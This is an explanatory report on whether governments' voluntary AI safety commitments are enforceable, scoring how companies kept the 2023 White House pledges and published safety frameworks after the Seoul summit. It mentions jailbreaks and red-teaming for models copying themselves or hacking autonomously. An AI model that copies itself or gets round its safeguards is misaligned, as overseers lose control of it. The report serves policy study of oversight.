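# Do government-convened industry working groups produce enforceable AI commitments?

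## What are these commitments, and what would make one enforceable?

Since 2023, governments have repeatedly convened the companies that build advanced AI systems and obtained written safety promises from them. The promises cover matters such as testing a system before release, protecting it from theft and telling the public what it can and cannot do. Some fit on three pages, while others run to several chapters and explain how to comply with a statute. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes to a government when no law requires it to. A signatory is a company that formally signs one.

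Governments have reasons to seek voluntary promises. A minister can obtain one in weeks, whereas a statute may take years. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies can also try different methods of keeping a promise and apply one set of practices in several countries. The paper also lists drawbacks. Without the threat of a penalty, a company may stay out, sign and do nothing, or carry out part of its promise in a way that outsiders cannot verify. Voluntary promises are also less likely than laws to change a whole market, so even a willing company can struggle where a measure depends on suppliers and competitors acting too.

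### A pledge, a stand-alone code and a code tied to a statute

The simplest product of such a gathering is a pledge that executives sign or announce. On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden brought Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to the White House, where the seven companies made eight promises. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they would test their systems' security internally and externally before release, share information about risks, and protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone could use to reproduce it). They would help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and report publicly on their systems' capabilities and limitations. They would also prioritize research on societal risks and build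 AI to help with "society's greatest challenges". Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

A document this short has little room for definitions, and small differences in wording can change what it covers. The July 2023 text applied only to generative models more powerful than any then released, and its examples of released models included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, it left out every model the seven companies already had on the market. Wang and colleagues note that when the second group signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model.

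A code of practice is usually longer. It is a written set of measures, often drafted with industry, that companies may choose to follow. Canada has one with no statute behind it. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), the federal industry department, issued it for generative AI in September 2023, after a public consultation that began only in early August, according to the OECD (2026). Developers of a system promise more than the "managers" who operate one, and both promise more for systems open to the public. For example, only developers of publicly available systems promise third-party audits before release. The 46 listed signatories include a bank, a telephone company and several research institutes, but not OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta. The department states that the code does not change existing legal obligations, such as those under Canada's federal privacy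 statute.

The European Union has a code with similar wording, but it accompanies a law, the AI Act, which places duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model. This is the Act's term for a model that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because of systemic risk, meaning the large-scale harm such models could cause. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives companies one way to show that they meet these duties, in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that don't sign the code must still comply with the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it follows the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

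### Who convenes, drafts, signs and checks

Presidents and prime ministers tend to convene pledges, which suit public events such as summits, while ministries and regulators more often produce codes. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced promises from sixteen companies, including Samsung, the Chinese developer Zhipu and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. The central promise in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) was that each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a company's policy on how it tests its most advanced models for severe risks and what it does when it finds them.

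Drafting practices vary. The White House set out the 2023 promises in a three-page document. The UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) took longer, and officials revised it after a call for views in the summer of 2024. According to the UK government's press notice (2025), they worked with the National Cyber Security Centre and a range of outside stakeholders. Independent experts drafted the EU code in a process open to many interested parties. The choice of drafter matters because companies know best which measures are feasible but also gain most from loose wording.

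Some codes have no signatories. Britain's AI cyber security code sets out principles for any organisation that develops or deploys AI, but compliance is voluntary, according to the law firm Hunton's *UK publishes AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Implementation Guide*. Organisations make no promise to follow the code, so they break no commitment by ignoring it. When a code does have signatories, critics at least know whom to hold to account.

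Governments have most often failed to arrange checks on whether companies keep their commitments. In 2023 the White House created no mechanism to monitor compliance or inform the public about it, which Wang and colleagues call a key design flaw. The Seoul signatories report on themselves. Each sets its own thresholds for intolerable risk, with outside input, and undertakes to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing its models and its adherence to its framework. Governments can also test models themselves. Four developers agreed to this at the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House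 pivots toward safety* (2026). The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under such agreements. In Europe, the Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models and chairs a taskforce of signatories meant to keep their application of the code consistent.

The most recent American arrangements differ in how much they make public. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which companies may give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials completed the detailed framework by their August deadline but would not reveal its contents. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that companies at a White House meeting agreed to the arrangement,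 while much of the industry did not know which models it covered. The White House accord of September 2026 is public, and it leaves the checking to auditors hired by the six signatories (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*; Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

The table lists the main instruments by date.

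| Date | Instrument | Convener | Signatories | Monitoring | Penalty for a breach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | White House | 7, rising to 16 by July 2024 | None | None | Wang and colleagues |
| September 2023 | Canadian code on generative AI | Federal industry department | 46 | None specified | None | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
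| November 2023 | Bletchley testing agreement | UK government | 4 | Government testing before release | None | Computer Weekly |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | UK and South Korea | 16 at first, more by February 2025 | Companies report on themselves | None | UK government; UK government |
| January 2025 | AI Cyber Security Code of Practice | UK government | No list | None specified | None | UK government |
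| July 2025 | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | European Commission | 21, plus xAI for one chapter | AI Office | Only through the AI Act | European Commission |
| May 2026 | US testing agreements | Commerce Department | 3 | Government testing | None announced | Axios |
| August 2026 | US framework for testing before release | White House | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Fortune |
| September 2026 | Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (deadlines added in December) | White House | 6 | Auditors whom the companies hire | None announced | Duball; Stan |

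### A ladder of enforceability

Commitments fall into four levels according to what would happen to a company that broke them. This classification is more useful than the common division into binding and non-binding.

At the lowest level of enforceability, a company faces no consequences for breaking a commitment. The 2023 promise to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges is at this level because it is so vague that almost any AI company can point to some project in medicine or climate science, and nobody could show a breach. Secrecy has much the same effect as vagueness, at least for the public, because outsiders cannot tell when a company breaks a framework they have never read.

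At the next level of enforceability, a company that breaks a commitment damages its reputation. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework before the French summit is a good example, because it named a document and a deadline, and any journalist could check whether the document had appeared. The harm to the company depends on whether customers, investors, staff or officials care, and a company with a strong product may be able to tolerate bad publicity.

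Indirect enforcement means that breaking a commitment triggers a penalty under another law. The 2023 promise to report publicly on a system's capabilities and limitations could be enforced this way, because a company that misdescribes its product may violate a ban on deceiving consumers. But someone with the power to bring a case must choose to do so and must prove what that law requires, which may be much more than a broken promise.

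The highest level is direct enforcement, meaning a penalty or an order for breaking the commitment itself. The safety and security chapter of the EU code comes closest, but the penalties there are for breaching the AI Act duties that the chapter helps companies meet. Few commitments will reach this level, because once a government can punish a company for breaking a commitment, only the decision to sign is still voluntary.

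A commitment can become more enforceable only if somebody can tell whether the company has kept it. Wang and colleagues found that the 2023 text gave no criteria that could settle this. For instance, companies committed "generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams and to protecting children. A court would have as much trouble as a journalist in judging whether a company had kept that commitment, whatever the penalty for breaking it.

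### Three tests

The obvious test of any of these instruments is legal force, meaning whether a regulator, court or customer can impose a consequence, and on which rung. It is also the easiest test to apply, since most of the answer is in the documents and the related statutes.

The second test is whether companies measurably changed what they do, and its result can be quite different from the first. A promise with no legal force may still change conduct if a safety team uses it to win a budget argument, or if executives fear that falling short will lead to a law. The regulatory threat is how likely companies think binding law is. A code backed by a statute may change very little if the companies were already doing everything in it.

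The third test is whether the commitment brought binding rules closer or delayed them. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) calls the pledges "an important bridge to government action", and the companies said they intended to keep to them until regulations on the same issues came into force. On this view, a pledge gives legislators a first draft and some experience of what works. But a pledge may also delay law, because legislators have less reason to push for a bill after the industry has promised to behave, and the threat of regulation that produced the promise fades once the companies have signed. A commitment could improve conduct a little while delaying a law that would have improved it a lot, so passing the second test does not mean it passes the third.

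### Publishing, doing, and doing anyway

The test of behaviour is the hardest to apply honestly, partly because researchers mostly see documents. Wang and colleagues judged companies on their own disclosures and acknowledged the limits of this. Only one of the eight promises in 2023, the one on public reporting, required a company to publish anything. A company might guard its model weights well without disclosing how, since a detailed account could help a thief. Judged by its disclosures, it would look the same as a company with no safeguards.

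An impressive published policy can also mislead, because the company may not follow it, or may stop following it when a rival's launch makes the tests inconvenient. Safety frameworks are especially open to this doubt because they describe plans. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes them as setting out tests and measures that developers "intend to implement" as their models grow more capable. Publishing a framework therefore shows only that the company kept a promise to publish one. Showing that engineers ran the tests, or that a bad result ever delayed a release, requires separate evidence, such as an outside evaluator's findings or a regulator's inspection.

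Even when a company plainly does what it promised, it may have meant to do so all along. We can't observe what companies or lawmakers would have done without the commitment, but for several AI promises there is good reason to think the outcome would have been much the same. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, headed the list of promises in July 2023. Within days, WilmerHale observed in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) that many AI companies already did it. Slaughter and May made the same point about testing in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, and asked whether companies that already published some facts about their models and withheld others would now release any more than they were happy to. Three years later, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police'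 AI development* that the companies were already taking, or had previously promised, some of the measures in the new White House accord.

Selection partly explains this. Companies have a say in what they sign, and they most readily agree to do what they already do or what is profitable. Reporting a model's capabilities, for example, is good advertising, and Wang and colleagues note that market forces clearly encourage it. A company's doing so is therefore almost no evidence that promises change what companies do.

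No method of judging whether a commitment changed a company's conduct is very satisfying. One can compare the company's conduct before and after it signed, but AI companies were changing fast anyway, and a practice that appeared in 2024 might have come with larger models and larger safety teams. Comparing signatories with similar companies that didn't sign works only if there are enough of them, and most of the leading American developers signed the early pledges. The most telling evidence is probably conduct that went against a company's commercial interests and that competition would not have produced, such as a delayed launch or the release of an unflattering test result. Wang and colleagues propose that signatories publish a report on what they did about each commitment six months after making it, partly so that readers can tell whether the commitment changed anything. Such a report would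 help, but it would still be the company's own account of what it would otherwise have done.

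## Did companies keep the 2023 White House commitments?

Companies kept some of the commitments, as far as outsiders can tell. In the most complete count so far, Wang and colleagues found public evidence that, by the end of 2024, the average signatory had done about half of what it had promised. There is much less evidence on whether the companies did these things because of the commitments.

### What the companies signed

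The seven companies that signed in July 2023 mostly developed large general-purpose models. The eight that signed in September were more varied, according to the White House's list: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Nvidia is best known for chips and Palantir for data-analysis software. Apple signed in July 2024. All sixteen took on essentially the same eight commitments, including one to protect model weights, which has less relevance for companies that train few models of their own.

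The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the commitments under broad headings, but some of the details are specific. Companies had to give "significant attention" in red-teaming to weapons, hacking, the use of tools, bias and a model's ability to copy itself. They would limit access to model weights to staff whose jobs required it, and run a programme to detect insider threats. Their public reports would include safety evaluations and the results of adversarial tests. The promise to mark AI-generated content covered only audio and visual material, not a chatbot's text.

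Within days of the July version, CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the scope clause excluded any model no more capable than GPT-4, including future ones, and probably excluded specialised systems too. A company could have released any number of such models without having to test them or report on them. The clause applied only to commitments that mentioned particular models, so it did not limit the promises on research and education.

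In September the White House closed part of this gap by measuring each company against its own best model, but it also loosened some of the duties. The September text, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), required companies to attend to the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Companies would share information in ways consistent with privacy laws, regulations and their contracts. They write many of those contracts themselves, so they could use this exception to withhold a good deal of information.

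On the day of the July announcement, Fortune (2023) noted that some commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The commitments also had no deadlines. There was no official monitor, so academics and journalists checked whether companies complied, mostly using what the companies chose to publish.

### Turning promises into scores

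Wang and colleagues, four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own words for each. They scored 16 companies on every indicator, which gave 480 scores. A company earned a point if its public documents, up to 31 December 2024, contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator required. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so a company got no point for work it had not publicly documented.

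For indicators about a particular model, the assessment used the company's flagship, which was o1 for OpenAI and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic. Some flagships may have fallen outside the scope clause. Microsoft's, for example, was Phi-4, a small model arguably no more powerful overall than GPT-4.

Two of the researchers used the same rubric to separately score every company on each indicator of whether it had shown that it kept its commitments. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and all four researchers then discussed the rest. The researchers call this substantial agreement, which is a little generous. Two people who each answered yes at random about half the time would agree on about half the scores, so 75.6% is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. The researchers attribute the disagreements mainly to the ambiguous wording of the commitments and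 the uneven detail in companies' documents.

One vague commitment was to empower trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of a product. The researchers required a company to name such a team explicitly and its documents to indicate that the team had the resources or authority to address risks. Two companies passed. Google's trust and safety team reviews products before launch, and Inflection's safety team may block malicious users. OpenAI failed because it described a Safety and Security Committee but no trust and safety team. Microsoft also failed, although it had a responsible AI council. Anthropic failed too, even though it describes faster safety work as a goal of the whole company.

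A slightly different test, such as whether any internal body can delay a launch, might have produced a different list. The scores also don't measure whether Google's reviewers have ever stopped a product, which most people would want to know about an empowered team.

The researchers were more lenient when a company took a constructive step, giving it credit even if its other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. This leniency raises the totals, while the strict scoring of companies that disclosed nothing lowers them.

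### Where the points went

The table lists the eight commitments with the points that Wang and colleagues awarded across all sixteen companies.

| Commitment | What it involved | Points awarded |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team models | Internal and external testing across a list of risks | 17 of 48 (35%) |
| Share information on risks | Exchanges with companies and governments, and membership of a forum | 34 of 64 (53%) |
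| Protect unreleased model weights | Secure storage, restricted access, detection of insider threats | 11 of 48 (23%) |
| Encourage outsiders to report faults | Bounties, contests or prizes, or a wider bug bounty | 11 of 32 (34%) |
| Mark AI-generated audio and visual content | Watermarks or data on origin, detection tools, work on standards | 59 of 64 (92%) |
| Report publicly | Capabilities, limitations, suitable uses, test results | 72 of 112 (64%) |
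| Research societal risks | Safety research, privacy, child protection, trust and safety teams | 35 of 64 (55%) |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | Research, training for students and workers, public education | 17 of 48 (35%) |

Together, the companies scored 256 of 480 points, or 53%, although the abstract of the published version by Wang and colleagues gives 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft fairly close behind. Meta and Amazon followed, then IBM at 53%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

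The abstract gives 17% for model-weight security, but the scores in the table add up to 11 out of 48 points, or 22.9%. The difference comes from Palantir, which has all three points by default in the table because it does not develop frontier models, but is listed in the text among eleven companies with zero. Without Palantir's points, the total is 8 out of 48, or 16.7%. Leaving the company out altogether makes it 8 out of 45, or 17.8%. A figure close to 17% is fairer, since a company deserves no credit for guarding weights it does not have.

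Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each earned two of the three points, and for every indicator, at least one company disclosed enough to pass. Companies have good reason for some secrecy here, but others could presumably disclose as much as those that passed.

The watermarking score, by contrast, is inflated. Eight companies, including Anthropic and Nvidia, automatically got all four points because their flagship models do not produce images or audio. They account for 32 of the 59 points awarded. The remaining companies averaged about 84%, still the best result for any commitment. Many of them follow a shared industry standard for recording a file's origin. Apple had announced that it would label AI-generated images but offered no evidence of having done so, and scored zero. Removing the automatic points for both weights and watermarks lowers the average across all eight commitments only from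 53% to about 50%.

The rubric may be too harsh on third-party reporting. The White House text let a company either create bounties, contests or prizes for finding faults, or add AI systems to an existing bug bounty. Wang and colleagues scored these options as two separate indicators, so a company that chose only one got half marks even though the text allowed it. If either option is enough, eight of the sixteen companies kept the commitment.

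The bounty commitment was easy to keep. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first signing, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out that a bounty could exclude many problems with models and still arguably comply. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran bounties that excluded jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Stein-Perlman also said that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models, but Wang and colleagues, citing a company document from 2023, gave OpenAI full marks for including them.

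Companies were less willing to publish unflattering information. All sixteen described what their models could do, but only five published evaluations of severe dangers, such as helping people build weapons. Only five published the results of adversarial tests used to judge whether a model was fit to release. Only Anthropic and OpenAI published both.

All sixteen companies earned the point for joining an information-sharing forum, because they belonged to a consortium that the US AI Safety Institute had set up. Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute access to their models. The researchers required a standing arrangement for sharing non-public information, so a federal sales contract or an appearance before the Senate did not count.

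### What other reviewers found, and what the companies replied

On the first anniversary of the July signing, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done about each commitment. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, Heikkilä found evidence of investment in safety research and of technical work such as red-teaming and watermarking, but less evidence of information sharing, third-party reporting and public reporting.

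They consider their findings largely the same. That is right for red-teaming if the comparison is limited to the same companies. The seven July signatories earned 57% of the available points, and the other nine earned 19%. The two reviews differ more on public reporting. The July signatories earned 76% of the points for it, but two-thirds of the points they earned were for describing capabilities, limitations and uses, the easiest parts of the commitment to satisfy.

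Published documents can also make a company look better than it is. OpenAI earned all three red-teaming points for o1. But Transformer cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed an earlier model, GPT-4o, through internal testing in a week. "We basically failed at the process," a whistleblower told the Post. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk named in the White House text. Meta replied that it did test for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, complained that even where companies reported comprehensive red-teaming, outsiders did not know what the companies had tested for or found.

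Miller (2024) reported in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* that the companies said they were working to fulfil the commitments by giving the government and the public information about their technology and its risks. Meanwhile, former employees and board members of major AI companies were taking warnings to US lawmakers.

In December 2024, the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, asked signatories for evidence about both the White House commitments and an accord on AI and elections that 27 companies had signed in Munich that February. Its *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) scores only the Munich accord, so it is not a second measurement of the White House commitments, although the accord also had eight commitments and no independent checks.

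The Brennan Center took companies at their word, yet those that reported addressed on average only about two-thirds of the Munich commitments. About 85% gave information to Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee. Fewer than half submitted an update to the accord's own website, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Companies may have found a senator harder to ignore than a think tank. If so, accountability to a legislator matters even when the promise is voluntary.

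In an unscored reply on the White House commitments, Amazon (2025) wrote that it had tested its Nova models extensively in-house and had worked with other companies on red-teaming methods for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The researchers had given it no point for external red-teaming because they had found no relevant evidence in its public documents. Google's reply, also unscored, addressed each commitment in turn. As evidence that it had kept the commitment on information sharing, it cited a later set of promises, the Seoul commitments it signed in 2024.

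Inflection sent the most candid answer. Eighteen months after promising external red-teaming, it was still "exploring ways to involve independent expert teams". It wrote that it encrypted its model weights and let only authorised staff with additional background checks handle them, but it scored zero for weight security. It also wrote that it had no formal watermarking system yet, but it scored 100% for watermarking because its flagship models produced only text. Nobody has checked the encryption claim, but if it is true, a reader who took the scores as a description of Inflection's conduct would have underestimated its weight security and overestimated its watermarking.

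### Did the commitments change what companies did?

In the score table of Wang and colleagues, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4% and the ten other companies averaged 40.7%. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created the forum days after the July 2023 announcement, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its aims include safety research, best practices and sharing information with lawmakers and others, according to Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*.

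The Forum plausibly resulted from the commitments, because the companies had just promised to "establish or join a forum" of this kind. That does not show that the Forum improved its members' conduct. The comparison between members and non-members is partly circular, since each member got two points for belonging. Without those two indicators, the gap narrows only from about 34 percentage points to about 30, so most of it has some other source.

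The Forum's members probably scored higher because of the kind of company that joins. All six were among the seven companies that signed in July 2023. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, the same as Adobe and Stability AI, which signed later. This is only one company, but its score is some evidence against the idea that signing early was what mattered. The Forum's members all develop their own large models and publish long technical documents about them, which is the kind of material that earned points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better.

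Some credited actions also came before the commitments. The researchers' automated search went back to the start of 2023, more than six months before anyone signed, and a few sources are even older. Both of Meta's points for helping with society's greatest challenges depend on company pages from 2022, and Salesforce's point for protecting children depends on a page from 2019. Google told the Brennan Center that its commitments built on work it had started in 2014.

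The paper has no scores for what the companies had published by June 2023, or for developers that never signed, such as xAI and the French company Mistral. Its scores therefore can't show whether a company changed its conduct.

Red-teaming is probably the best evidence that the commitments had an effect. The score of 35% understates how common the practice had become, because the rubric required companies to disclose which risks they covered. Salesforce reported 19 internal exercises and two external ones but scored zero, as did Adobe, Apple, IBM and Inflection, which also described some testing. By the end of 2024, 15 of the 16 companies, all but Palantir, had some public account of red-teaming, counting participation in outside events. Several of these companies were not competing to build the most powerful models, so the practice had spread well beyond the developers best known for it.

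The White House may well have helped by giving sixteen companies the same list of risks. A safety team at Adobe or Salesforce could cite a public promise when it asked for money. But customers were also asking harder questions as AI products spread, and rivals were publishing test results that others could copy. The evidence is also weak for Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI, which got the point for external red-teaming by taking part in a single public challenge in 2023, although the commitment was to test every major new model within scope. The commitments probably made red-teaming somewhat more common and more standard among the later signatories, and had less effect on the leading developers, many of which were already doing it.

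Several people told Transformer that the commitments were a good first step. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, thought that voluntary testing could not be enough indefinitely and that the country would eventually need "external assessments with teeth".

These scores describe the end of 2024, and the leading developers have since replaced the models involved, so a company's score is a poor guide to whether it keeps the commitments today. Wang and colleagues note that after the change of president, the government rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but did not undo the companies' commitments. Companies that keep a public record will be the easiest to score again. Anthropic, for example, publishes a page that lists each of its commitments next to what it has done about them, although the company itself decides whether that is enough.

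The White House tailored at least one later pledge to the companies making it. In 2024 it obtained commitments from AI developers and data providers to prevent the use of AI to create and spread image-based sexual abuse. It gave Meta and Microsoft different obligations to reflect the different platforms through which such images spread. Wang and colleagues consider this a better design than giving every company the same list, which can include commitments that don't apply to some of them. Palantir, for example, had no model weights to protect, and their paper gave it full marks for protecting them in one part and zero in another.

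## Did companies keep the promises made at the AI summits?

Twelve of the twenty companies that signed the main summit promise, made in Seoul in May 2024, have published the safety framework it called for. Several did so within weeks of the deadline, which suggests the deadline helped. Companies have a much worse record on the part of the promise that could cost them most, which is to stop building or releasing a model whose risks they can't control.

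### From Bletchley Park to Seoul

Before the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and several did. At the summit, four developers agreed to let governments test models before release. A more demanding kind of policy already existed, in which a company says in advance which dangerous abilities would make it add safeguards or stop. METR, a non-profit, had introduced the idea earlier in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023.

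At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. Under the UK government's text, each company also explains how it chose the thresholds, gives examples of situations that would cross them, and describes what it will do if a model reaches them. "In the extreme", it promises not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard can keep the risks below the thresholds. Companies had to publish all this by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025.

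The text also repeats the eight White House promises of 2023 almost word for word. Developers from France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates thus took on commitments that the White House had obtained mostly from American firms.

Some of the wording lets companies avoid the commitments. The promises cover only "frontier AI", defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company slightly behind the leaders can argue that it has no such model. Companies may withhold commercially sensitive information if, in their own judgement, disclosure would harm them more than it would benefit society. Their approaches "may evolve in the future", as long as they announce the changes and give reasons. But according to a note to the text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, which is a firmer standard than anything in the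 2023 pledges.

### Who published a framework

Four more companies signed after the summit. The table groups all twenty by what they have published, according to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| What the company published | Signed at Seoul | Signed later |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
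| A related document | IBM, Samsung | None |
| No framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. Neither document is the policy on severe risks that the companies promised.

The timing of companies' frameworks is some of the better evidence that a voluntary commitment changed what they did. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three frameworks. Bengio and colleagues report that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve, so no more than five had one when the year began. METR's list of 8 February 2025, two days before the deadline at the Paris summit, included eight companies. At least three companies therefore published frameworks in the five or so weeks before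 the deadline.

The deadline may only have led companies to publish some of these documents sooner. The EU had already passed its AI Act, and the drafters of its code for general-purpose models were planning a similar duty. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so its effect was on the companies that did not yet have one.

xAI met the deadline only with a draft and published its final version in August 2025, six months late. Mistral, a French company, missed a deadline tied to a summit in Paris. It still had no framework in the summer of 2026, and neither did Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For this index, a panel of seven outside experts graded nine developers on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and the index gives companies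 credit for answering its own survey, so the overall grades partly measure cooperation with the institute. Its record of who has published what is more solid.

Four of the nine developers in the index had no safety framework. Two of them, Mistral and Z.ai, had signed the Seoul commitments, while DeepSeek and Alibaba had not. The panel gave each pair the same grades for safety frameworks, one D- and one F. The institute notes that companies without frameworks got some credit for having signed relevant commitments, but one reviewer dismissed these as "generic and used only as a reference". Four companies are too few to prove much, but signing seems to have made little difference to their grades.

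### What a framework contains

In a typical framework, a company names a danger, defines the level of ability at which a model would make that danger much worse, and describes the safeguards it will then need. OpenAI, for example, sets a "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which a model reaches if it could meaningfully help a novice with basic relevant training create a known threat. OpenAI says it will not release such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI's framework then requires safeguards even during development.

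There is some evidence that companies act on these documents. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone build a biological weapon. The protections included tighter security, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring. These measures cost money and can annoy customers, so they are stronger evidence than a published plan. But the companies that took them are the three developers whose frameworks predate the Seoul summit, and none of the measures required a company to give up a model.

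According to METR's December 2025 comparison of the twelve frameworks, nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine state conditions for halting a release, and eight state conditions for halting development. Only six companies' frameworks do all three: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By this count, fewer than a third of the twenty signatories published a framework with the main elements they had promised in Seoul.

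The other six vary a good deal. Amazon and xAI have thresholds and conditions for halting a release, but no conditions for halting development. Cohere's framework has none of the three elements. It deals mostly with harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, while the Seoul promise was about severe risks from the most capable models.

METR checked only whether each element was present in a company's framework. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if a model nears a danger threshold. These are four of the six companies with the most complete frameworks. The institute's index does not cover the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

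### How firm the promises are

SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, scored the twelve frameworks as they stood in late 2025. It used 65 weighted criteria in four equal groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Scores on each criterion ran from 0% for ignoring it to 100% for meeting the highest possible standard. Firm commitments earned more than phrases such as "we may consider".

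Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, G42 at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

These scores measure companies' written promises, not their conduct, against a very demanding standard. The researchers describe the standard as aspirational, and they adapted it from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which took decades to develop their practices. A score of 18% therefore doesn't mean a company does 18% of what it reasonably could.

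A hypothetical company that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. That score is a better guide to what was feasible, and companies could evidently have promised much more without inventing anything. But some companies can make promises more easily than others. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five leading developers, and a company whose models are far from any danger threshold can more easily make strong promises about what it would do on reaching one.

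The gap was widest in governance, where the imaginary company would score 75% and the median score was 20%. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors, so AI companies had examples to copy. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. None promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Every framework scored below 25% on stating how much risk the company would accept in terms an outsider could check. That seems inconsistent with the note in the Seoul text about assessing whether a model has crossed a threshold.

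Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was studying them, and both weakened some of their promises. In its February 2025 draft, xAI said it would have outside testers attack its safeguards. The August version says only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. The draft also committed xAI to notifying law enforcement immediately in some situations, but the August version says it "may notify" them. The August version also drops specific capability thresholds that were in the draft. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability.

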